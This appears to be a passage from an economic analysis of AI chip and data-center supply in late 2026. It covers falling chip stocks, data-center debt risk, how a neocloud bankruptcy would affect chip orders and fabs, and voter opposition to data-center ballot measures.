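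Investors had already become more cautious. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 29% between the end of October and November 20, despite strong quarterly results. But Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12, so Nvidia's fall is a poor measure of demand for chips. Investors had also been too pessimistic before. Patel recalls that Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares dropped in late 2025 because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay the two companies, and OpenAI then raised $110 billion.

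Debt is a more serious concern, because it could stop construction even while customers want more inference. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Roytburg reports Morgan Stanley's warning that falling token prices could put at risk up to $300 billion of bonds, which neoclouds had issued to build data centers that did not yet have tenants.

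If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips would probably keep running under a new owner, since they would still earn more than the cost of their electricity. Rents would fall and inference would become cheaper for a while. But lenders would later finance fewer data centers, AI companies would order fewer chips, and TSMC would have less reason to finish the fabs it planned for 2028 and 2029. If demand then recovered, wafers would be in short supply again.

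On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 measures on data centers and sided against the data centers in nearly every case (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Developers can often build elsewhere, so these local votes will hardly reduce the number of chips the world can run. If the opposition spread to many more places, companies would order fewer chips because they had nowhere to put them. Wafers would then no longer be the tightest limit, but inference would still be scarce.
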